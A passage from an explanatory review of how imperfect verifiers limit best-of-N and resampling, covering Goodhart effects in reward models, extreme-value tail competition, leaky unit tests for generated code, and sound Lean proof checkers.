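Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those in the verifier's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a verifier may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it long after extra length stops helping. Its error then depends on the answer, and search favours the answers where the error is largest. They interpret β as mostly this effect, and attribute the part of the shortfall that grows linearly with d to regressional Goodhart. When a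 commenter on the forum post doubted that the effects separate so neatly, leogao replied that independent noise can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. They find that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the most that the search may move the generator's output in nats.

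Their theory assumes a large stock of possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. They prove that the gain over an ordinary answer is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the brackets limits the gain from search, because a shift of K nats can raise the mean of a normal distribution by at most σ√(2K). This matches the initial linear rise in d that Gao and colleagues measured. The second term reflects the verifier's limited information. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so the best possible choice is the top answer among the roughly 2pM relevant ones. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

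The lower bound comes from comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks those answers completely. Search can then pick the best of the roughly p√(2M) answers that are relevant, for a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both terms in the minimum are large. Because log √M is half of log M, the upper and lower bounds on the gain differ by a factor of only about √2.

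This theory predicts a ceiling on true reward but no decline, because the verifier in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. A higher score therefore always means a better answer on average. A trained network may not use its data that well, and Gao and colleagues measured the decline with verifiers that did not.

To test the square-root-of-log-M rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained verifiers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter generator wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average true reward each verifier reached at any N. For the smallest verifier, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a rule based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The rule also fit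 reasonably well when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

These results clearly show that returns to data diminish very fast. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because a rule based on log M alone explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest verifier and did slightly better than the square root when that verifier's labels were noisy. The square root had a clear statistical advantage only for the two larger verifiers. The experiment kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

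The theory also suggests how far to extend the search when more data becomes available. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). Under best-of-N, K is about log N − 1. Setting this equal to the data term in the upper bound makes N proportional to M, so ten times the comparisons support ten times the samples. In the lower bound, N is proportional to √M, so ten times the comparisons support only √10, or about 3.2, times the samples. If a tenth of all answers are relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.1), the supported number of samples is:

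| | 30,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | about 16,000 | about 163,000 |
| Lower bound | about 66 | about 210 |

The bounds on reward differ by a factor of √2, but this becomes a factor of several hundred in the number of samples, and nobody knows the right value of p for a real set of prompts. The bounds are therefore more useful for deciding how much to increase N than for choosing its initial value. In this example, ten times as many labels would raise the best achievable gain by only 12% under the upper bound and 17% under the lower one. The experiments tested the height of the peak, so the advice on how fast N should grow still rests mainly on theory.

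## Why wrong answers can come to hold the top score

The curve that OpenAI's researchers fitted to gold-model rewards rises and then falls, but they had to measure its constants separately for each verifier. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) derive a rise and fall from the verifier's scores, for problems where every answer is either right or wrong. Whether best-of-N returns a correct answer depends only on whether the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the wrong ones.

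If the generator is right with probability p, N candidates include about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. The average scores of the two groups matter most when N is small, but when N is large, each group has many chances to produce an unusually high score, so which group gets the top score depends on the upper tail of each group's scores. A verifier can therefore rank typical answers well and still select a wrong one, because it gives a few wrong answers the highest scores.

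### Why spread eventually beats the average

The average height of ten people is roughly the same as that of ten thousand, but the tallest of ten thousand is much taller than the tallest of ten. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how such maxima grow. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with average μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The highest of m scores is then about

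μ + σ√(2 log m).

As the number of draws grows, the average contributes the same amount to the top score, but the factor that multiplies the spread rises from about 2.1 for ten draws to 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. A group with a lower average but a larger spread will therefore eventually overtake the other group.

The bell curve is only an example. For nearly all common continuous distributions, the distribution of the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes. One applies to thin upper tails like the bell curve's, another to thick tails, where extreme values are fairly common, and the third to scores with an upper limit. Yano and colleagues' argument covers all three.

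### Four patterns

With two candidates, the verifier's choice matters only if one is right and the other wrong. Accuracy therefore rises from one candidate to two if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. What happens at very large N depends on which group has the stronger upper tail. Combining the two gives four patterns:

| Pattern | From one candidate to two | Limit at large N | Condition for bell-curve scores | Share of real cases |
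|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises | 100% | Correct answers have the higher average and the larger spread | 18% |
| Delayed gain | Falls | 100% | Wrong answers have the higher average, correct ones the larger spread | 1% |
| Rise then fall | Rises | 0% | Correct answers have the higher average, wrong ones the larger spread | 71% |
| Steady decline | Falls | 0% | Wrong answers have the higher average and the larger spread | 10% |

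(If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the long run. The last column comes from an experiment on real reward-model scores, described below.)

For accuracy to rise and then fall as more answers are sampled, the verifier's scores must vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Normally distributed noise that is unrelated to quality would give both groups the same spread, so it could not produce this pattern. This agrees with the earlier result that such noise never makes the selected answer worse on average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that normal noise can push best-of-N below random selection if the noise is largest for the worst answers. It also explains that thick-tailed noise can cause a decline even if it is unrelated to quality, because an extreme score then gives almost no information about the answer.

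### The crossover formula

Setting the approximate maxima of the two groups equal gives the point where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log N) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log N).

Here c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Solving for N gives

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. Then N* = exp(1/0.18), or about 259. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.2 instead, N* = exp(1/0.08), or about 268,000. This change of 0.1 multiplies N* by about a thousand, so small errors in the measured spreads can make an estimate of N* useless.

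The formula also leaves out the generator's base accuracy, p. The table below gives accuracy calculated directly from the two bell curves in the first example, for a generator that is right half the time and one that is right a tenth of the time:

| Candidates | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 25 | 71% | 22% |
| 259 (N*) | 64% | 17% |
| 3,200 | 50% | 10% |

N* is the same for both generators, although one's accuracy never gets much above 22%. It is also a poor guide to the best number of candidates, which is around 15 to 25 here. In the example with a spread of 1.2, accuracy peaks at about 78% near N = 100, far below the N* of 268,000. Accuracy starts to fall well before the two maxima are level, because each new top score is then less likely to belong to a correct answer than the one it replaces.

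Yano and colleagues warn that N* marks the crossover, not the exact optimum, but report that it agreed well with the best N in their simulations. These examples show that N* can be far above the best N. It is also only a rough estimate of the crossover, because √(2 log m) overestimates maxima at moderate sizes. For 259 draws, the formula gives 3.3 standard deviations above average, but the true figure is about 2.8. When p is 0.5, the maxima actually become equal at about 3,200 candidates, by which point search has lost all its gains. N* is therefore more useful as a warning of a coming decline than as a sampling budget.

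### Slower progress than with a perfect verifier

If each of N candidates is independently correct with probability p, a perfect verifier fails only when all of them are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, the failure rate is 35% for ten candidates and 0.003% for 100. An imperfect verifier can fail even when many candidates are correct, and each new batch brings more wrong answers that might get the top score.

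Progress is therefore much slower even when accuracy approaches 100%. For bell-curve scores where correct answers have a larger spread (σ_c) than wrong ones (σ_w), Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls roughly as N^(−((σ_c/σ_w)² − 1)), where N is the number of candidates, apart from factors that change more slowly. If σ_c is 1.2 times σ_w, the exponent is −0.44, so ten times as many candidates cut the failure rate by a factor of only about 2.8, ignoring those slower factors. With equal spreads, progress is slower still. If the averages differ by one standard deviation and each candidate has a 50% chance of being correct, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 lowers the failure rate from about 6% to only 1.6%.

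### Scores from real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested which pattern real verifiers follow, using the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. The data cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs drawn from MATH, GSM8K, programming contests and a set of formal proofs. Six reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-N 1,000 times at each value of N.

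Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% they also had the smaller variance, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall. For example, when the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B scored GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the variance was 1.4 for wrong answers and 0.49 for correct ones.

The 71% figure counts cases that meet the condition, but in many of them accuracy may not decline at any practical N. With the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over all problems kept rising, from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192, so the crossover may often lie beyond 8,192 candidates. The bell curve may also describe the tails poorly. On MATH answers by Pythia-12B, an older and weaker generator, the Skywork model's scores passed a statistical test for a bell curve in 41% of cases for correct answers but only 9% for wrong ones. A skewed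 version of the curve passed in 56% of cases for correct answers and 41% for wrong ones. Tests on thousands of answers can reject a curve over small departures, but N* depends heavily on small differences in the tails.

Gui and colleagues looked for actual declines and found few. They tested learned reward models on 65 combinations of task and model, with 32 answers per prompt, and all the clear failures were in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and GSM8K and scored them with four reward models. None showed a statistically clear decline when given the question. When one of them was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by 6 points at 256. These pools are much smaller than Yano and colleagues', so the two sets of findings are compatible, but Gui and colleagues' results suggest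 that declines are uncommon at the number of answers most people sample.

The average quality of selected answers can rise even as the number of bad selections grows. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. As N went from 1 to 32, the average true reward improved, but the number of selected reviews that the verifier wrongly rated acceptable rose from 104 to 210 out of 1,000. This is partly because the highest of 32 scores is far more likely than a single score to pass the verifier's threshold for "acceptable". Even so, a developer who relied on passing scores would let through about twice as many bad reviews.

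### Stopping early without labels

The crossover formula needs the averages and spreads of correct and wrong answers, but nobody knows which answers are correct at inference time. Yano and colleagues estimate these quantities from the scores alone:

1. After each new candidate, fit two overlapping bell curves to all the scores so far on the question.
2. Treat the curve with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
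3. If the lower curve has the larger spread, calculate N*.
4. Stop once the number of candidates has reached both N* and a minimum of 32, and return the answer with the highest score.

The table gives results for a maximum of 8,192 candidates. "Declining problems" are those where the researchers found that more search eventually lowered accuracy.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with stopping | Declining problems, 32 candidates | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, with stopping | Compute saved |
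|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule reduces compute by between a fifth and a third with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it is much less effective at preventing the decline. On the declining problems, always stopping at 32 candidates would have been considerably more accurate than the rule for all four reward models, as one would expect if N* often comes too late. However, a fixed limit of 32 would lower overall accuracy by several points, and no one can tell in advance which problems will decline.

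The rule also treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers. In 11% of cases, wrong answers had the higher average. In most of those they also had the larger spread, so if the fitted curves matched the two groups, the rule would never stop the search and accuracy would not change. The rule would do harm in cases of delayed gain, by stopping the search before accuracy recovers, but only 1.4% of cases met that condition. Requiring the averages to differ by at least one point reduces that share to 0.4%, while 57% of cases would still meet the condition for useful stopping.

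### What the ROC curve determines

Dorner and colleagues describe the same competition without assuming a particular distribution of scores. They use the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). At the bottom-left corner, the threshold is so strict that no answer passes, and at the top-right corner it is so lenient that every answer does. A verifier that guesses at random produces the diagonal between these corners, while a good one produces a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens.

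The steepness at the bottom-left corner determines accuracy at very large N. It measures how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive one of the very highest scores. If this ratio is L and the generator's accuracy is π, best-of-N approaches

Lπ / (Lπ + 1 − π).

For a generator that is right 30% of the time, a ratio L of 4 gives a limit of 63%. A ratio of 1 gives 30%, no better than a single answer. If the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves, and the curve for wrong answers has the larger spread, L and the limit are both zero.

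Many real verifiers have a maximum score that both correct and wrong answers can receive. Iyengar shows that when best-of-N breaks ties among these answers at random, its accuracy approaches the share of them that are correct as N grows. With a judge that marks out of ten, accuracy would therefore level off somewhere between 0% and 100% unless only correct answers or only wrong ones received a ten.

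The gain from a second candidate depends on the area under the ROC curve, A, which is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. If each candidate is correct with probability π, accuracy with two candidates is π² + 2π(1 − π)A. At π = 0.3 and A = 0.8, that is 43%. The area is a common summary of verifier quality, but it reflects little of the curve's bottom-left corner, so two verifiers with the same area can have completely different accuracy limits as the number of candidates grows.

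Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy cannot fall with more candidates if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. A higher score is then always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one, so accuracy can decline only if a higher score is a worse sign somewhere in the range. The paper's August 2026 revision adds the same condition to its abstract, where the claim that accept-or-reject resampling beats best-of-N at equal compute now covers only questions with concave curves.

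### Why small trials cannot predict large searches

Dorner and colleagues prove that for any imperfect verifier and any number of candidates n, there are other verifiers whose accuracy is almost identical up to n but approaches 0% or 100% with more candidates. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall to 0%, but accuracy that will plateau can still look the same at first as accuracy that will approach 100%.

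Milder versions of this appeared with real models. On one GSM8K question, with answers from Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for several verifiers up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at low compute, but a clear gap opened with more samples. A developer who compared them in a small trial would have seen no reason to use the larger one.

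The proof concerns verifiers that could exist, and real ones may be more reliable. Gui and colleagues give a more practical limit on how wrong a forecast can be. Suppose a verifier has a hidden fault that affects only the top fraction δ of its scores. With N candidates, the chance that the selected answer comes from that region is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, so the fault can change accuracy by at most that much. A fault in the top 0.01% of scores can lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point with 100 candidates, but by up to 63 points with 10,000. The only direct way to find such a fault is to test the verifier with as many candidates as it will score in use, which requires labeled answers.

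## Unit tests as the verifier for generated code

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Code is convenient for studying a verifier's mistakes because researchers can use a small test suite as the verifier and a much larger one to check which accepted programs are correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this design to test whether a weak model that generates programs until one passes can match a strong model that generates only one.

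### Small test suites checked against large ones

The problems come from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises whose tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many hidden tests to the same exercises. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, the system generated programs until one passed the original tests, then submitted that program. They counted it as correct only if it also passed the hidden tests.

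The generators ranged from older models such as CodeGen and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, and included the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere Command families. For each HumanEval exercise, the researchers had at least 200 programs per model, with 1,000 from Command Light because it so often failed to produce a passing program. For each MBPP exercise, they had 50.

One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also truncated each number to an integer. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed a hidden test with decimals. Other accepted programs dropped repeated items, failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Accepted programs that were wrong also tended to be less readable than correct ones. They more often ignored instructions about naming, line length and comments.

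Weaker generators had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. This share fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose on both HumanEval and MBPP. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

The hidden test suites also have faults. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP exercises on which every program that passed the original tests failed the hidden ones, mainly because of a bug in how the hidden tests compared outputs. On the remaining exercises, any mistakes the hidden tests miss would make the true error rates higher than reported.

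### Why more attempts do not raise the ceiling

As with any accept-or-reject verifier, more attempts at an exercise make it likelier that some program passes, but not that a passing program is correct. Iyengar gives the exact chance that resampling submits a correct program within N attempts:

S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here s is the probability that one attempt passes the tests, and a is the probability that it passes and is correct. As N grows, S approaches a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct, so accuracy cannot exceed that share.

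If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy is above a weak model's ceiling, the weak model cannot match it with any amount of compute. Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. The estimates exclude exercises on which a model never produced a passing program, so they are less certain for the weakest generators. Command Light still had no passing program for a substantial share of exercises after 1,000 attempts.

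The ceiling on accuracy can be very low even when the tests look good. Suppose the tests accept every correct program (a true positive rate of 100%) and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct programs and 500 wrong ones, of which 25 pass, so about 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. With the same tests, if only 1% of attempts are correct, 1,000 attempts produce 10 correct programs and 990 wrong ones, of which about 50 pass, so about 83% of the accepted programs are wrong.

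The table gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong for three false positive rates:

| Attempts that are correct | 25% false positive rate | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 50% |

If the generator succeeds once in 100 attempts, the tests can pass only about one in every 1,900 wrong programs if 95% of accepted programs are to be correct. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers, such as a sound proof checker, doesn't limit the accuracy of accepted answers in this way.

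Tests can also reject correct programs. If the tests never accept incorrect programs, these rejections only increase the number of attempts needed, which is why Stroebl and colleagues treat them as the lesser problem. If the tests accept some incorrect programs, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling on accuracy, because the ceiling depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Halving the true positive rate lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the false positive rate.

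### When another attempt is not worth making

A wrong program that passes its tests may do more harm than no program, especially if the bug creates a security hole. To account for this harm, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a reward of 1, no submission a reward of 0, and a wrong submission a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, with no penalty for making more attempts. They then replayed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval exercise in 1,000 random orders.

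With any realistic penalty, the average reward rose and then fell as the number of attempts grew, and the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

This decline differs from overoptimisation. Best-of-N can replace a correct answer with a wrong one that scores higher, but resampling stops at the first program that passes. If errors aren't penalised, extra attempts therefore never lower its reward. They do harm only by turning "no answer" into an answer that is probably wrong.

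The reason late answers are probably wrong is that exercises vary in difficulty. Most are either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones produce a passing program within a few attempts and drop out, so later attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where correct programs are rare. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of exercises are easy, the generator solves easy ones 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Those values give the following figures for an exercise on which all earlier attempts have failed:

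| Attempt | Chance that the exercise is hard | Wrong share of programs accepted at this attempt | Highest penalty at which the attempt is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62% | 0.6 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt would be expected to do more harm than good.

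Real exercises do not fall so neatly into two groups, and the decline was much slower for some generators. With more attempts, the wrong share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore make many more attempts when the penalty was low. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for this difference. They also have no data on the penalty in real software work, so 10 attempts is not a general limit.

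### How far to trust an answer found late

The number of attempts a search needed is evidence about whether the accepted program is correct. With the 5% false positive rate above, a generator that is right half the time needs about two attempts on average to get a program accepted, and one that is right 1% of the time needs about 17. A program accepted on the first try therefore probably comes from a problem the generator can solve, but if acceptance took 17 tries, the problem may well be one it can't.

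Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this with human graders. Their domain is mathematics, and they use the accepted answers as training data, so their result bears on code only by analogy. The verifier compares the final answer with a key, and a false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, and three mathematics PhDs checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group:

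| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the step from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be. Only one person graded each solution, so we can't tell how often the graders would disagree. Grades from the two language models showed the same trend, but their rates were half the human rates or less. A developer who used either model to audit the verifier would have badly underestimated the problem.

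Rao and colleagues also show when an accepted answer is no evidence that the generator can solve a problem. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, a generator that can never solve a problem will still have about one answer in 20 accepted, so an acceptance rate of one in 20 doesn't show that the generator can solve the problem.

This reasoning assumes that the false positive rate is the same on easy and hard problems. If wrong programs for hard problems fail more obviously, trust in a passing program should fall more slowly than calculated. Stroebl and colleagues did not need this assumption when they replayed attempts, and they still found that the share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

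### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

In October 2026, Iyengar repeated the comparison of weak and strong generators using the HumanEval and MBPP programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. For new data, he ran 80,403 programs from three generators on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. He used the public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests to determine whether each program was correct.

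Iyengar reports that he replicated the earlier finding, but he measured a different rate. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as generators get stronger. Iyengar measured the false positive rate, the chance that a wrong program passes, which rises. On HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking 17 models by this rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The result was nearly the same for 10 models on MBPP, and the three CodeContests generators came out in the same order.

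Both findings can be true, because a strong generator may make far fewer mistakes even if they are much harder for the tests to catch. Suppose a strong generator is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. In 1,000 attempts, the tests accept 850 correct programs and about 47 wrong ones, so 5% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weak generator is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the tests accept 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones, so 12% are wrong.

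Iyengar also found that when the verifier gives scores, the effect is partly due to calibration. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. When he set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would produce. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator can only measure the tests' error rates again or write better tests.

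### What better tests can do

The natural reply to Stroebl and colleagues is to improve the tests. The ceiling comes from wrong programs that pass, and the table above shows that letting fewer through would raise it a great deal. The CodeContests data support this. The public tests let through no wrong programs on most problems, and success there was still climbing at the largest budgets. It rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the budget grew from 4 to 256 units per problem, where one unit covers one program from an 8B model, so the ceiling clearly was not limiting the search in that range.

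*Test-Time Self-Play* compared seven verifiers of varying strength on 28 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 70% of the time. Three were artificial test suites that rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and a fourth verifier rejected nothing. The other three used the benchmark's public tests (about 3 per problem), its private tests (about 37) and both together. Drawing more programs improved resampling mainly when the tests were strong.

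The choice of tests mattered more than the number. The suite that rejected 75% of wrong programs averaged only 1.5 tests per problem. The researchers could choose such effective tests because they already had many programs they knew were wrong, which a developer facing a new problem would not have.

The paper proposes a method that needs no verifier. The model writes practice problems related to the target, trains on them and then attempts the target again. This raised the average share of correct programs by 35 percentage points, but it had almost no effect on the nine problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time, where the false-positive ceiling is lowest.

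Good tests are hard to write because each one needs a correct expected output. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* that, for competition problems, producing that output can be as hard as solving the problem. A common workaround is to generate only inputs, run every candidate program on them and favour the programs whose outputs agree with the most others. Random inputs work poorly for this because a correct program and a subtly wrong one give the same output on most of them. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests selected better programs than 64 random inputs did.

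Ma and colleagues trained a language model to look for more revealing test inputs. The model receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs code to explore how the programs behave, and earns a reward if it finds a valid input on which they differ. Selection accuracy with these inputs was up to 10–15 percentage points higher than with strong existing methods. On the olympiad problems, the model's inputs worked better than the official ones.

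An input that separates two programs does not show which one is right, so the method chooses by vote and has the same weakness as majority voting. In the *Test-Time Self-Play* experiments, voting on program behaviour worked well when the correct behaviour was the most common, did much worse when it was second, and failed when it was third or lower. Correct behaviour was the most common on only 10 of the 28 problems. On every problem that Qwen3-8B solved less than 30% of the time, some wrong behaviour was more common than the right one. Better inputs therefore help most on problems where the generator is already fairly reliable.

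### Tests written by a model

Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, which developers seldom have for a new task. They expected tests written by language models to be worse, partly because such tests may reject correct programs, but did not settle the question.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Trap* that a model that writes tests from the same description as the generator can also make the same mistake. They inserted one misleading sentence into programming task descriptions and left the hidden tests unchanged. They then had five code models write 64 programs per task, across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, and used generated tests to choose among them.

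The accuracy of the chosen program fell in all 11 combinations. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, from 85.8% to 72.0%. Coverage fell less, from 90.5% to 84.0%, so poorer candidates explain only part of the drop. The share of tasks where a correct program was available but the tests selected a wrong one rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. This share also rose in the other ten combinations.

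With the misleading sentence present, fewer of the generated tests could expose the error. In the tasks that the researchers analyzed, the share of the 32B model's tests containing an input that contradicted the sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence instead had little effect. When the researchers kept the same candidate programs and removed the misleading sentence only from the instructions for writing tests, selection improved with all three models they tried, which is good evidence that the tests themselves caused the poor selection.

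Drawing more programs or generating more tests in the same way recovered little of the loss. A separate robustness check that did not rely on the misleading sentence recovered more, gaining 5.4 points. The researchers planted these errors, so the experiment does not measure how often real task descriptions mislead a model. But it means that a larger generated test suite can leave the false positive rate almost unchanged for the mistakes the generator is most likely to make.

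Tests that people have checked carefully also contain errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had coding agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects found in an audit of its own test suite. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In one task, a minimal program could pass without solving the differential equations the task was supposed to be about. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The count may understate false positives, because a surprising failure gives developers a reason to inspect the test, while a wrong program that passes usually does not.

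## Proof checkers as cheap and reliable verifiers

A proof checker examines every step of a proof and, if it works as designed, never accepts an invalid one, whereas a unit test can pass a wrong program because it tries only a few inputs. The checker is weak only in that it could not find the proofs it checks. It can still safely guide a far more capable generator, because checking one small step at a time takes no mathematical insight.

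### What a proof checker does

Lean, the checker used for all the results below, is a programming language and proof assistant. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. One rule, for example, permits inferring "B" from "A" and "A implies B". If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

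*Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a small kernel lets people verify a finished proof without trusting the much larger software that helped write it. For the same reason, they do not need to trust a language model that wrote the proof. Even if the model produced it through guesswork or faulty reasoning, the formal statement follows from the axioms if a sound kernel accepts the proof.

### Why more search does no harm

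Accept-or-reject resampling draws answers until the verifier accepts one, so its maximum accuracy depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. A sound proof checker never does, so the maximum is 100% for any generator that sometimes produces a correct answer.

Suppose a generator writes a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts. About 99% of the accepted answers would be wrong with a test suite that passed 1% of wrong answers, but none would be wrong with a sound proof checker. Accuracy with the checker therefore equals coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is valid, which is 63% for 10,000 attempts and 99% for 50,000. Best-of-N is just as safe, because no wrong answer can get the top score.

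A checker can still reject good work. Lean stops checking a proof that takes too much computation, and a proof with a sound idea fails if one step has a gap. As with tests that accept no wrong programs, these rejections only mean that the search needs more attempts.

### Three theorems

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that in August 2026 dozens of agents running a Claude model took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the model wrote about six billion tokens to produce it.

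Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens as the agents in the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But the researchers gave them a head start of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) already proved in the first run.

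The second theorem is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom, an AI mathematics company, describes how its staff directed dozens of agents that wrote a computer-checked version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

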